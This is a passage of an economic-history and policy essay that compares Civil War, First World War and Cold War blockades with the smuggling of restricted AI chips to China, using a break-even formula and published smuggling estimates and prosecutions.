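| 1862 | 43,550 | 48,913 | 92,463 | 47% |
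| 1863 | 132,127 | 26,488 | 158,615 | 83% |
| 1864 | 159,288 | 12,675 | 171,963 | 93% |
| 1865 | 28,197 | 1,301 | 29,498 | 96% |

Smuggled exports rose until the last months of the Civil War, even as the Union navy grew, because the blockade runners changed ships and ports. Wilmington handled a tenth of the steamers' cotton in 1862 and seven-tenths in 1864. But even in 1864, their best year, the runners carried only about 4 per cent as much cotton as the United States had exported in the year before the war. Those pre-war exports were about 1.77 billion pounds, nearly all of it grown in the South.

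### Why trade fell further than the capture rate

Trade from southern ports fell by more than 90 per cent in the twelve months after the war began, when the Union blockade was at its weakest. Captures alone cannot explain the fall, because the navy stopped about a quarter of the steamers and less than a fifth of the Gulf traffic. Symonds argues that most ships never tried to run the blockade. Surdam, in *The Vulnerability of the Union War Effort to Naval Attacks*, likewise writes that the mere announcement of a blockade brought the ports' international trade to a standstill.

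The effect of the Union blockade in its first year is hard to judge because the Confederacy was also withholding its own cotton, hoping that idle mills would force Britain to intervene. Burton Hendrick, quoted in the online discussion *How successful was the US blockade?*, argued that English ships stayed away in the first winter simply because there were no cargoes to collect. Southerners also burned cotton, about a million bales by the summer of 1862 according to a British consul's estimate.

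Neither explains the later years, when the Confederacy badly wanted to sell. The best evidence for those years is the gap between cotton prices in the South and in England. The American Battlefield Trust's *The Blockade Runners*, an account by the naval historian James Soley, gives the price as fourpence a pound in Wilmington and two shillings, or 24 pence, in England. Cotton was cheap on the dock because too few ships were willing to take it. If the South had simply run out, the price there would have been high.

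Blockade runners mostly brought in what the Confederate army needed. By Wise's figures, they supplied 60 per cent of the Confederacy's arms, a third of the lead for its bullets, the ingredients for three-quarters of its powder and most of the cloth and leather for its uniforms. They were much less successful with heavy goods such as rails and locomotives, which are bulkier than rifles and worth less for their size. The Confederacy's railways wore out with little hope of replacement.

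Historians still argue about what the Union blockade achieved. Hummel (2004), in *Review of Northern Naval Superiority*, lists Wise and Frank Owsley among the sceptics, who point out that the blockade leaked until the war's last year and that the South never lost a major battle for lack of arms. An article in American Heritage goes further, blaming the shortages on the failure of land transport and on Union armies, and says that Wilmington exported $65 million of cotton in the last year of the war. That figure looks far too high, at least if measured in gold. The cotton in Surdam's 1864 total for the port's steamers would have fetched about $22 million even in England, at two shillings a pound.

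Surdam and Stanley Lebergott disagree, arguing that the blockade did its damage indirectly. Coastal shipping stopped, so freight moved onto railways that could not carry it, and food rotted in one district while another went hungry. Hummel finds the railway argument persuasive but thinks Surdam overreaches in suggesting that the blockade alone might have broken the Confederacy. Surdam credits the blockade with combined army and navy operations that the Union would have mounted anyway. The worst single blow to southern trade was a conquest, the capture of New Orleans in April 1862. Both sides can be right about their own part of the economy, since the army got its rifles while the civilian economy decayed.

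The Union also supplied its enemy. Lebergott (1981) estimated in *Through the Blockade* that smugglers took 608,000 bales of cotton overland to the North, more than all the cotton in Surdam's table. Northern mills paid for it in gold and goods. General Sherman complained that Cincinnati did more to supply the Confederacy than Charleston did.

### What a smuggler can afford to lose

These numbers raise a question about any blockade: what share of shipments must the blockader stop before smuggling no longer pays?

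Suppose a smuggler buys cargo for 1 and can sell it at its destination for 1 + m, where m is the markup. The smuggler pays a running cost c on every attempt. The blockader catches a share s of attempts, and each time the smuggler loses the cargo plus L, which covers all other losses, such as the ship, a fine, or time in prison.

The expected profit on one attempt is the chance of success times the sale price, less the cost of the cargo, the running cost and the expected extra loss:

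(1 − s)(1 + m) − 1 − c − sL

This simplifies to m − c − s(1 + m + L). Profit falls to zero when the interception rate reaches

s* = (m − c) / (1 + m + L)

Below s* a smuggler who doesn't mind risk will keep going. Above it, the smuggler should stop.

A steamer leaving Wilmington in 1864 might have carried 400 bales of 500 pounds each. At fourpence a pound the cotton cost about £3,300, and at two shillings it sold for £20,000, so m is 5. Lebergott's estimate of running expenses comes to roughly $28,000 for a round trip. Half of that, for the outward passage, is about £2,900, or 0.9 times the cost of the cotton. Lebergott's figure for the first cost of the *Banshee*, the most celebrated of the runners, was $168,000, or about £34,600, which makes L about 10.4. Then

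s* = (5 − 0.9) / (1 + 5 + 10.4) = 0.25

So, by a rough estimate, the owner could afford to lose the ship on one outward passage in four. The estimate leaves out the profit on the inward cargo, which would raise the limit, and the share of the hold that the Confederate government claimed from 1864, which would lower it.

Even so, it fits well with what the shipowners did. Lebergott used Price's lists to estimate capture rates for around 1863 of 10 per cent at the Carolina ports, 26 per cent in the Gulf and 31 per cent in Georgia. The steamers went to the Carolinas, the only one of the three areas where the rate was well below a quarter. Lebergott cites the lower risk there as one reason the export trade settled at Wilmington and Charleston and did not develop further in Texas.

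The value of the ship affects this calculation most. A schooner was cheap and often sailed by its owner. If it was worth only as much as the cotton aboard, L would be 1 and, with the other numbers unchanged, the break-even rate would be 59 per cent. Smugglers are harder to deter when they have less to lose besides the cargo, which may be why small craft kept running in the Gulf long after square-rigged ships had given up.

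Price matters almost as much. If a stricter blockade doubles the markup from 5 to 10, the steamer's break-even capture rate rises from 25 to 43 per cent. Scarcity makes evasion more profitable, so a blockader who wants to hold smuggling down has to catch a growing share of the traffic as trade shrinks. Civil War Encyclopedia's *Naval Battles* describes this happening at the end of the first winter, when cotton was expensive abroad and cheap in the South, and high prices for war materials also helped draw Liverpool merchants into the business.

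Economists disagree about how profitable blockade running was. Lebergott calculated that fewer than one runner in ten made more than a single trip, and concluded that the risk of capture wiped out most of the reputed profits. Hetherington and Kower (2009), in *A Reexamination of Lebergott's Paradox About Blockade Running*, used the same lists and got a very different result. Their later article also corrected an error in Lebergott's calculation and judged the *Banshee*'s reported return of 700 per cent quite plausible. Wise's average of four passages per steamer fits Hetherington and Kower's result better, and so does the speed with which investors ordered expensive new ships. Older ships could also make many trips. The *Robert E. Lee*, a fast passenger steamer built before the war and later bought for the Confederacy, ran the blockade 21 times before the Union navy captured her.

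The formula has limits. Insurance replaces a small chance of ruin with a known fee, which helps cautious merchants take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the summer of 1862, a British consul reported premiums of 7 to 15 per cent on European ships and cargoes bound for the South. Someone smuggling for a government may not care about profit, and will continue past s* if the cargo is important enough.

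### Germany, 1914–1918

In the First World War the Royal Navy blockaded Germany from a distance, because mines and submarines made it too dangerous to patrol off German harbours. It closed the Channel and the gap between Scotland and Norway and inspected whatever tried to pass. Few ships evaded it, but goods still reached Germany through the neutral Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, travelling on by rail, by barge or across the Baltic. Davis and Engerman write in *Naval Blockades in Peace and War* that goods from anywhere can be routed through neutrals, so a blockade that leaves the neighbours' trade alone may well fail.

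In November 1914 the Royal Navy seized the *Kim* and three other ships on their way from New York to Copenhagen, in neutral Denmark. Their cargo included 19.25 million pounds of lard. Denmark had imported an average of 1.46 million pounds a year before the war, so the four ships would have delivered thirteen years' supply in less than a month. The British prize court, which decided whether captures were lawful, inferred that most of the cargo was meant for Germany.

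A higher interception rate would have done little to stop this trade. The lard travelled openly to a lawful buyer, its papers were accurate as far as the quay, and any crime happened later, on a Danish railway. Both s and L in the formula were therefore close to zero. Britain had to find a way to act on what happened after delivery, in countries it did not govern and did not want as enemies.

Dutch bankers and shipping men founded the Netherlands Overseas Trust in November 1914. It was a private company because the Dutch government could not favour one side without endangering its neutrality. The Trust received goods from overseas and released them only to importers who promised in writing, with money at stake, that neither the goods nor anything made from them would go to Germany. Britain then let cargoes addressed to the Trust pass. Danish merchants' associations and a Swiss company made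 similar arrangements in 1915.

Guarantees were only as reliable as the people giving them, so Britain added a check that did not depend on anyone's honesty. It limited each neutral country to the amount it had imported for its own use before the war. Once the Danes had received a normal year's lard, the navy held up further shipments, regardless of who had guaranteed them. A quota limits the total that can leak without requiring a judgment on each cargo, because a country that resells its ration has to go without.

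In March 1916, Britain introduced the navicert, or navigation certificate, at the suggestion of the American consul general in London. Exporters applied to British officials before loading, and a ship whose cargo they had approved could pass the blockade without inspection. Ships without certificates faced delay and suspicion. This moved inspection from the North Sea to an office in New York and gave shippers a reason to volunteer information. Officials could also refuse British coal to shipowners who would not accept their terms. By then a Ministry of Blockade ran the system, and most of its work was with ledgers, ship manifests and blacklists. Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022) traces these methods into the economic sanctions of the League of Nations.

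Swedish iron ore still reached Germany across the Baltic, where British surface ships could not go. Danish and Dutch farmers fed imported fodder to their animals and sold the bacon and butter to Germany, so limiting their countries' lard imports did little to stop the trade in pigs. Britain reduced this trade by buying some of the produce itself, including much of Norway's fish catch. The blockade became properly effective against such trade only in 1917, after the United States, until then the largest neutral supplier, entered the war and required licences for its exports to neutral countries.

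Under blockade in the First World War, Germany tried carrying goods by submarine. The *Deutschland*, an unarmed cargo submarine, reached Baltimore in July 1916 carrying dyes and returned with nickel, tin and rubber. Its first voyage earned several times what the vessel had cost to build, but its sister ship disappeared on its maiden voyage. A few hundred tons of nickel and rubber mattered to German industry, but submarines like these could not have carried enough food to feed the country.

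Merchants on the blockading side again helped goods get through. Rear Admiral Montagu Consett, the British naval attaché in Scandinavia, spent much of the First World War protesting that British firms were selling goods to neutral countries near Germany. Some of these goods ended up in Germany, and others replaced local goods that could then be sent there. He believed this trade had prolonged the war. Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) traces the problem to the war's first weeks, when the government began to carry out a pre-war Admiralty plan to wreck the German economy quickly by using Britain's hold on shipping, insurance, credit and cables. The government then retreated because the plan hurt British business and angered the Americans.

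German imports still fell by about 60 per cent in real terms between 1913 and 1917, on the usual estimates. This was much less than the Confederacy's loss, as one would expect of a country with neutral neighbours on its land frontiers. Hunger and disease killed about half a million German civilians beyond normal mortality, not counting influenza, though a German official estimate of 1918 was 763,000. How many of these deaths the blockade caused is disputed, because the German army also took farm workers and horses, munitions plants competed with farms for nitrogen, and badly set price controls drove food onto the black market. Germany also replaced some lost imports itself. Its chemists had learned to make nitrates from air, which kept its guns firing despite a shortage of Chilean nitrate that might otherwise have stopped them.

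### CoCom, 1949–1994

Of the three cases, the Cold War embargo is the most similar to the chip controls because it concerned technology. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on goods that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom met in Paris, had no founding treaty and made decisions unanimously. Each member enforced the common lists through its own customs and courts, some more willingly than others.

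Cold War export controls relied mainly on paperwork descended from the navicert, rather than on a fleet or blockade line. The importing country certified that the buyer would not re-export the goods, and later confirmed that they had arrived. Evaders relied on countries outside the system. In 1983 customs officers in Sweden and West Germany seized parts of a powerful American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union. The dealer behind the shipment, Richard Müller, had ordered it through a company in South Africa. The United States responded in the mid-1980s by offering easier licensing to outside countries that adopted comparable controls, and neutral countries such as Sweden and Austria tightened theirs.

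Companies in member countries committed the most notorious breach of CoCom's export controls. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut metal along nine axes at once, which made it possible to shape submarine propellers precisely enough to reduce the noise that Western navies used to track the submarines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese licensing authorities that it was exporting a much simpler model, and the machines went to a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983. No inspector caught the deal, but an employee of the trading company that arranged it reported it to CoCom in a letter at the end of 1985, and it became public in 1987.

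Estimates of the harm varied widely. Some members of Congress talked of up to $30 billion to restore the US Navy's lead in detecting submarines, nearly two thousand times the price of the machines. Sceptics replied that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived. The Walker spy ring had told Moscow how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, which gave it a reason to make them quieter, and Norwegian police found that other Western firms had sold the Soviets machine tools for propellers in the 1970s. The machines probably speeded up an improvement that was already under way, but nobody has shown by how much.

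Documents leaked by a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, are an unusually good source on the whole Soviet programme of acquiring Western technology. He passed thousands of them to French intelligence in the early 1980s, including the Soviets' own accounts of what they had gained. A CIA paper of September 1985 drew on such material and reported that Western equipment and documents helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. Two of the main defence ministries credited the programme with saving them about half a billion roubles in research costs between 1976 and 1980, which the CIA put at roughly $800 million. Officials who wanted to please their superiors had reason to inflate the savings. Even if the figure is accurate, it is small compared with Soviet military spending in those years.

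From the late 1960s the Soviet bloc built its main family of computers as copies of IBM designs. It could smuggle in a machine, take it apart and eventually reproduce it, but by then IBM had newer designs, and Western analysts in the 1980s still judged Soviet computing to be years behind. It is hard to say how much of that lag CoCom caused, because central planning also led to poor electronics. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), an early history of the embargo, concluded that it had done little to slow Soviet growth.

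The Toshiba affair also shows how L, the loss a seller faces if caught, affects deterrence. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from the American market for three years, and the heads of the parent company resigned. If a firm stands to lose a hundred times the value of a shipment and the markup is 100 per cent, the break-even formula gives 1/102, so a 1 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the sale unprofitable on average. Toshiba Machine's managers presumably thought the chance was lower, or never imagined the penalty. A trading company created for one deal has almost nothing to lose, so no plausible threat will deter it.

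### Five regularities

Five patterns recur in these cases. They are stated here so that anyone can check them against the trade in chips.

1. Contraband travels lawfully as far as a neutral country and unlawfully only on the last leg. Nassau, Copenhagen and the non-members of CoCom all served this purpose. The blockader's own merchants and allies also supply a good part of it, and overland cotton, British sales to Scandinavia and the Toshiba machines were all leaks of this kind.

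2. Tighter enforcement pushes smugglers towards cargoes that are small for their value, and towards specialists who carry little else. Rifles and nickel got through, whereas locomotives and grain mostly did not. A good that is valuable, light and easy to hide should therefore leak more than the overall fall in trade would suggest.

3. Scarcity raises the price, and the price pays for more evasion. Smuggling should continue until the interception rate is near s*, and s* itself rises with the markup. If a blockader catches few shipments and the smuggled good still sells for little more than its lawful price, something other than interception is limiting the trade, or there is hardly any shortage.

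4. Blockaders gain more by closing the route than by catching more of the traffic on it. The Union did this by capturing ports and Britain by rationing neutrals. The evidence for quotas comes almost entirely from 1915 to 1918, when Britain controlled the sea and could make neutral governments accept them. CoCom managed only certificates, and it needed the neutrals' consent to extend them.

5. Total trade falls by much more than the interception rate, because most traders never try. The losses fall first on bulky goods and the civilian economy, while a determined government keeps its most urgent military needs supplied for years. A high success rate among smugglers is therefore poor evidence that a blockade has failed, and a large fall in trade is poor evidence that the enemy's army is short of weapons.

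## How many restricted chips reach China, and does blockade history predict it?

Historians of the Union blockade had port records and lists of captured ships, but nobody keeps such records for smuggled AI chips. Researchers instead start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered and estimate how many others there were. The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. This covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies own or rent elsewhere.

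### Estimating a hidden trade

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from diversions and from resales inside China.

The diversion estimate starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s, and the largest involves about 80,000 chips in servers made by the American company Super Micro. The twelve cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case and one involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total.

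Epoch AI then lowers the figure because some allegations may be false and some missing chips may not have reached China. It counts between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion for Super Micro, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. It also raises the figure because most smuggling probably never comes to light. Epoch AI guesses that investigators have found about a quarter of it. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI draws on estimated rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It thinks these are better guides than the rate for drug smuggling, because investigators who identify one chip smuggler can often find out about that smuggler's earlier shipments too.

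Most of the spread in the estimate comes from the detection rate, the share of the trade that investigators have found. In a simplified calculation, if half of the alleged 282,000 H100-equivalents reached China, the known cases account for 141,000. The total is then about 180,000 if investigators have found 80 per cent of the trade, 560,000 if they have found a quarter, and 1.4 million if they have found only 10 per cent. Epoch AI's full model, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Better information about the known cases would hardly narrow this range.

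The resale estimate relies on dealers advertising, which they do because selling these chips is legal in China. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024 it put the number of dealers between 38 and 150, and each dealer's sales between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, near the geometric midpoint of each range, would sell 120,000. The low ends of both ranges give under 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million.

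This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion, and got 660,000 with a narrower range than either. Some of that narrowing is only an effect of averaging, which makes the result look more certain if the estimates' errors are unrelated. Here the errors may be related, because five of the same cases appear in the evidence for both. The full range across the two methods, 180,000 to 2.3 million, probably reflects the uncertainty better.

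In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warned that sellers' figures were patchy and unreliable. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria then extended the estimate to the end of 2025.

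| Estimate | What it covers | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | 20,000–800,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips, 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
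| Epoch AI, combined | H100-equivalents, through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are off in the same direction.

Customs records are a way to check for smuggling without relying on dealers or indictments. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, whereas Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs and much less reason to mislead China's.

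Honest trade also produces gaps. When goods pass through a country's free-trade zone, that country may not count them as exports, even if the receiving country lists it as their origin. A customs category for servers includes many that contain no AI chips. If the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers at the prices in Epoch AI's case list, it would represent roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the 660,000. These chips are part of that total, so adding them to it would count them twice.

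Searching for individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips in trade data that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in all. The total is probably low because smugglers seldom write "Nvidia" on the paperwork, since a small trade would be hard to reconcile with the prosecutions. In news stories that CNAS collected, sellers described relabelling chips as tea or toys.

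### Three per cent of the world's chips, a third of China's

Epoch AI's ownership data imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the 660,000 smuggled into China are roughly 3 per cent of it. China had obtained about 1.2 million more from lawful imports and its own factories, so smuggled chips make up about a third of its total. That share would be a fifth at the low end of the smuggling range and well over half at the high end.

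These figures support different claims, but people quote whichever suits them. The 3 per cent figure suggests that smuggling on this scale could not bring China level with the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The 3 per cent figure is a poor measure of enforcement, however, because it depends mostly on how much everyone else buys. If Microsoft and Meta doubled their orders, the smuggled share of the world's chips would fall even if the number smuggled stayed the same.

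The smuggled share of China's compute matters for judging whether export controls limit what Chinese developers have to work with. If smuggling had supplied only 3 per cent of that compute, ending it would make little difference to them, but at a third it would make a large one. The share also depends on how many chips China imports legally. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, China had lawfully imported nearly $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Without those imports, the smuggled share would be about 40 per cent, so stricter licensing can make smuggling look worse even when the number of smuggled chips has not changed.

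The smuggled share of China's computing power has probably grown quickly. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent (range 1 to 40 per cent) of the training compute that China acquired in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because smugglers had switched to faster chips.

### Resellers and front companies

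In one of the two main routes Grunewald and Fist describe, shell companies in third countries buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a larger case of this kind from March 2026, in which three people were arrested. American investigators accuse them of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signing false statements that the servers were not for China. On a smaller scale, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips over about six months as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. Most of these institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry.

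In the other route, smugglers set up a real cloud company outside China, use it to buy large volumes of chips directly from server makers or Nvidia, and send some of them on to China. This takes far fewer people, and the orders look like ordinary business.

The Super Micro prosecution concerns a scheme of roughly this type that allegedly began around October 2023. According to the indictment, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 ordered servers on the defendants' instructions in quantities it could neither store nor use, and brokers then moved most of them to China. Prosecutors put the whole scheme at $2.5 billion, but the indictment expressly traces only $510 million of it to China, in April and May 2025. The group allegedly staged dummy servers for inspectors in December 2025.

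Much of this remains allegation, since only one of the three people charged has admitted guilt. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom the indictment calls a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Super Micro faces no charges and has cut ties with all three. Taiwan has separately indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, over forged documents that allegedly covered up server exports, according to Slashdot's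 *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

The Megaspeed case is less clear. The company began in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a cloud partner within four days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). It then imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Nvidia has since said that it accounted for substantially all of the missing chips by visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia's later account is right, the Megaspeed entry in Epoch AI's list should be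 zero, and the alleged total falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 170,000.

Later reports suggest otherwise. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reports that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments. Two people who know her told the outlet that about 240,000 restricted chips reached China this way, though it is unclear how many of them Megaspeed bought. Free Malaysia Today carries a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms installed chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, in a Shanghai data centre linked to her. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) cites internal documents recording contracts worth US$13.3 billion for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore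 dollars). The contracts don't prove that the hardware was delivered, and much of it may have stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent.

All of these reports came out after Epoch AI's estimate. Its median of 660,000 already includes a guess at what investigators had yet to find, so new cases don't simply add to it. But if the 240,000 chips were a similar mix to Super Micro's, they would amount to about 420,000 H100-equivalents, leaving little of the median for Super Micro and every other smuggler. If the report is accurate and most of the chips arrived before 2026, the median is probably too low.

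### Sales through gaps in the rules

Chinese companies have also obtained many chips without smuggling. Some were slowed-down models sold lawfully, such as the H800 and H20, and others went to foreign subsidiaries during the year when sellers were unsure whether they needed a licence. The only public figure for these subsidiary sales is "hundreds of thousands" of chips, from one anonymous source. Tolomia also describes an unsigned, undated paper that circulated in Washington and warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened". Both are weak evidence for an estimate, but if subsidiaries received only 200,000 chips and all were B200s, the total would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, not far below Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips.

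Epoch AI's total excludes these chips because they went to data centres in other countries. Counting them as smuggled would also confuse two failures that need different remedies. Smugglers knowingly break the rule and hide it, so the government needs inspectors and informants to catch them. BIS could close the subsidiary gap for new orders just by publishing guidance.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Legal sales of restricted chips have added much less recently. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the eleven months after Washington began allowing them in December 2025, fewer than the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find at Megaspeed.

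### Does smuggling chips pay?

The break-even formula for blockade runners, s* = (m − c) / (1 + m + L), requires values for the markup m, the running cost c, and the smuggler's other losses if caught, L. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times what server makers charge, but individual deals vary. One order of about 2,000 chips with a list price of $50 million sold for $103 million, while another of 4,800 chips with a list price of $180 million sold for $230 million.

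Suppose the markup is 0.5 and the running cost is 0.1, which is only an illustration because nobody has published smugglers' accounts. A shell company with nothing else to lose then breaks even at

s* = (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.27

A smuggler can afford to lose somewhat more than one shipment in four. Penalties lower this threshold quickly. American law lets BIS fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so L is about 2 for a company that BIS can make pay, and much higher for one that would lose access to Nvidia's products.

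| Other losses if caught (L) | Break-even interception rate, markup 0.5 | Break-even interception rate, markup 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shell company) | 27% | 45% |
| 1 | 16% | 30% |
| 2 (maximum civil fine) | 11% | 23% |
| 10 (ruin of a substantial business) | 3% | 8% |

Interception looks very low. *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million that were declared as computer parts. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Fortune, 2026) covers a similar seizure in October. Together they are worth about 1.6 per cent of a year's flow through Malaysia, if the gap that Juniewicz found is all smuggling. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the flow dates from 2024 and 2025, the seizures date from 2026, and some seizures may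 be unannounced. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, a shell company would still make money at a 50 per cent markup.

The formula therefore predicts that smuggling will continue, and it has. But if interception is around 2 per cent and costs are around 10 per cent, competition among smugglers should also push the markup down to about 12 per cent, the break-even point, and buyers in China have been paying markups of 50 to 100 per cent. Either smuggling costs much more than the illustration assumes, with several layers of middlemen each taking a cut, or something other than seizures limits how many chips smugglers can get. The second explanation fits the cases well, because most of the effort in them went into placing the order, which required a plausible company, an approved partner or a false end-user statement. Licence checks and wary salespeople may keep more chips out of China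 than customs officers do.

Investigators also tend to discover smuggling long after the goods have arrived, when the smuggler can no longer lose the cargo. Smuggling is then profitable as long as the chance of discovery times L is less than m − c. If a quarter of the trade comes to light, as Epoch AI guesses, and the fine is twice the value of the goods, the expected penalty is 0.5 times their value. That exceeds the profit of 0.4 at a 50 per cent markup, so smuggling would lose money on average if everyone whom investigators identified paid the full fine. At a 100 per cent markup it would still be profitable. In practice, CNAS notes, smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Three of the cases it studied probably earned the smugglers $140 million, compared with BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

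### Testing the regularities

The five patterns from the Confederate, German and Soviet cases fit the chip trade unevenly. The fit is closest on routes. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have served as Nassau and Copenhagen did, receiving the goods lawfully before the illegal last leg. Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia has required permits for exports, trans-shipments and transits of American AI chips since July 2025, but servers still pass through. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer told a press conference it had shipped the server to Malaysia. The blockading country's own merchants are also involved, if the charges against Super Micro's co-founder are true.

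Smugglers under a blockade favour compact, valuable cargo, and few goods are as compact for their value as restricted chips. The 72 servers that Malaysia seized were worth about $180,000 each. Such a server weighs somewhat more than 100 kilograms, so air freight would cost well under 1 per cent of its price. Smugglers have also moved towards faster chips. On Epoch AI's figures, the average smuggled chip was worth 0.9 of an H100 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025, though Nvidia's newer products would have raised that average anyway. Specialists have mattered less than they did in 1863, when blockade runners used fast steamers, because crates of servers can go through an airport and almost any company can act as a front. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings in which a drone distributor owned restricted Nvidia servers, bought from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller, and rented them to the AI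 developer Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the filings.

The evidence that scarcity increases smuggling by making it more profitable is mixed. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips into China in about three months, according to the Financial Times, and grey-market demand appeared to drop when Washington lifted the restriction in July. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price. Yet the markup on chips was 50 to 100 percent, far below the 500 percent on cotton shipped out of Wilmington, and CNAS cites a September 2024 report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. The shortage seems to have been moderate, probably because Chinese companies could also buy H20s, use Huawei's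 processors or rent chips abroad, which limited what they would pay smugglers.

The United States has barely tried closing routes, so it is hard to test whether that works better than catching more of the traffic on them. The Diffusion Rule's country quotas, the nearest equivalent to Britain's rationing of neutrals, never took effect. A ration might well have caught the Super Micro shipments. OBON of Bangkok, the company that reportedly received them, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run the hardware, and Grunewald notes that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The quantity was as suspicious as the thirteen years' supply of lard that arrived in Copenhagen within a month.

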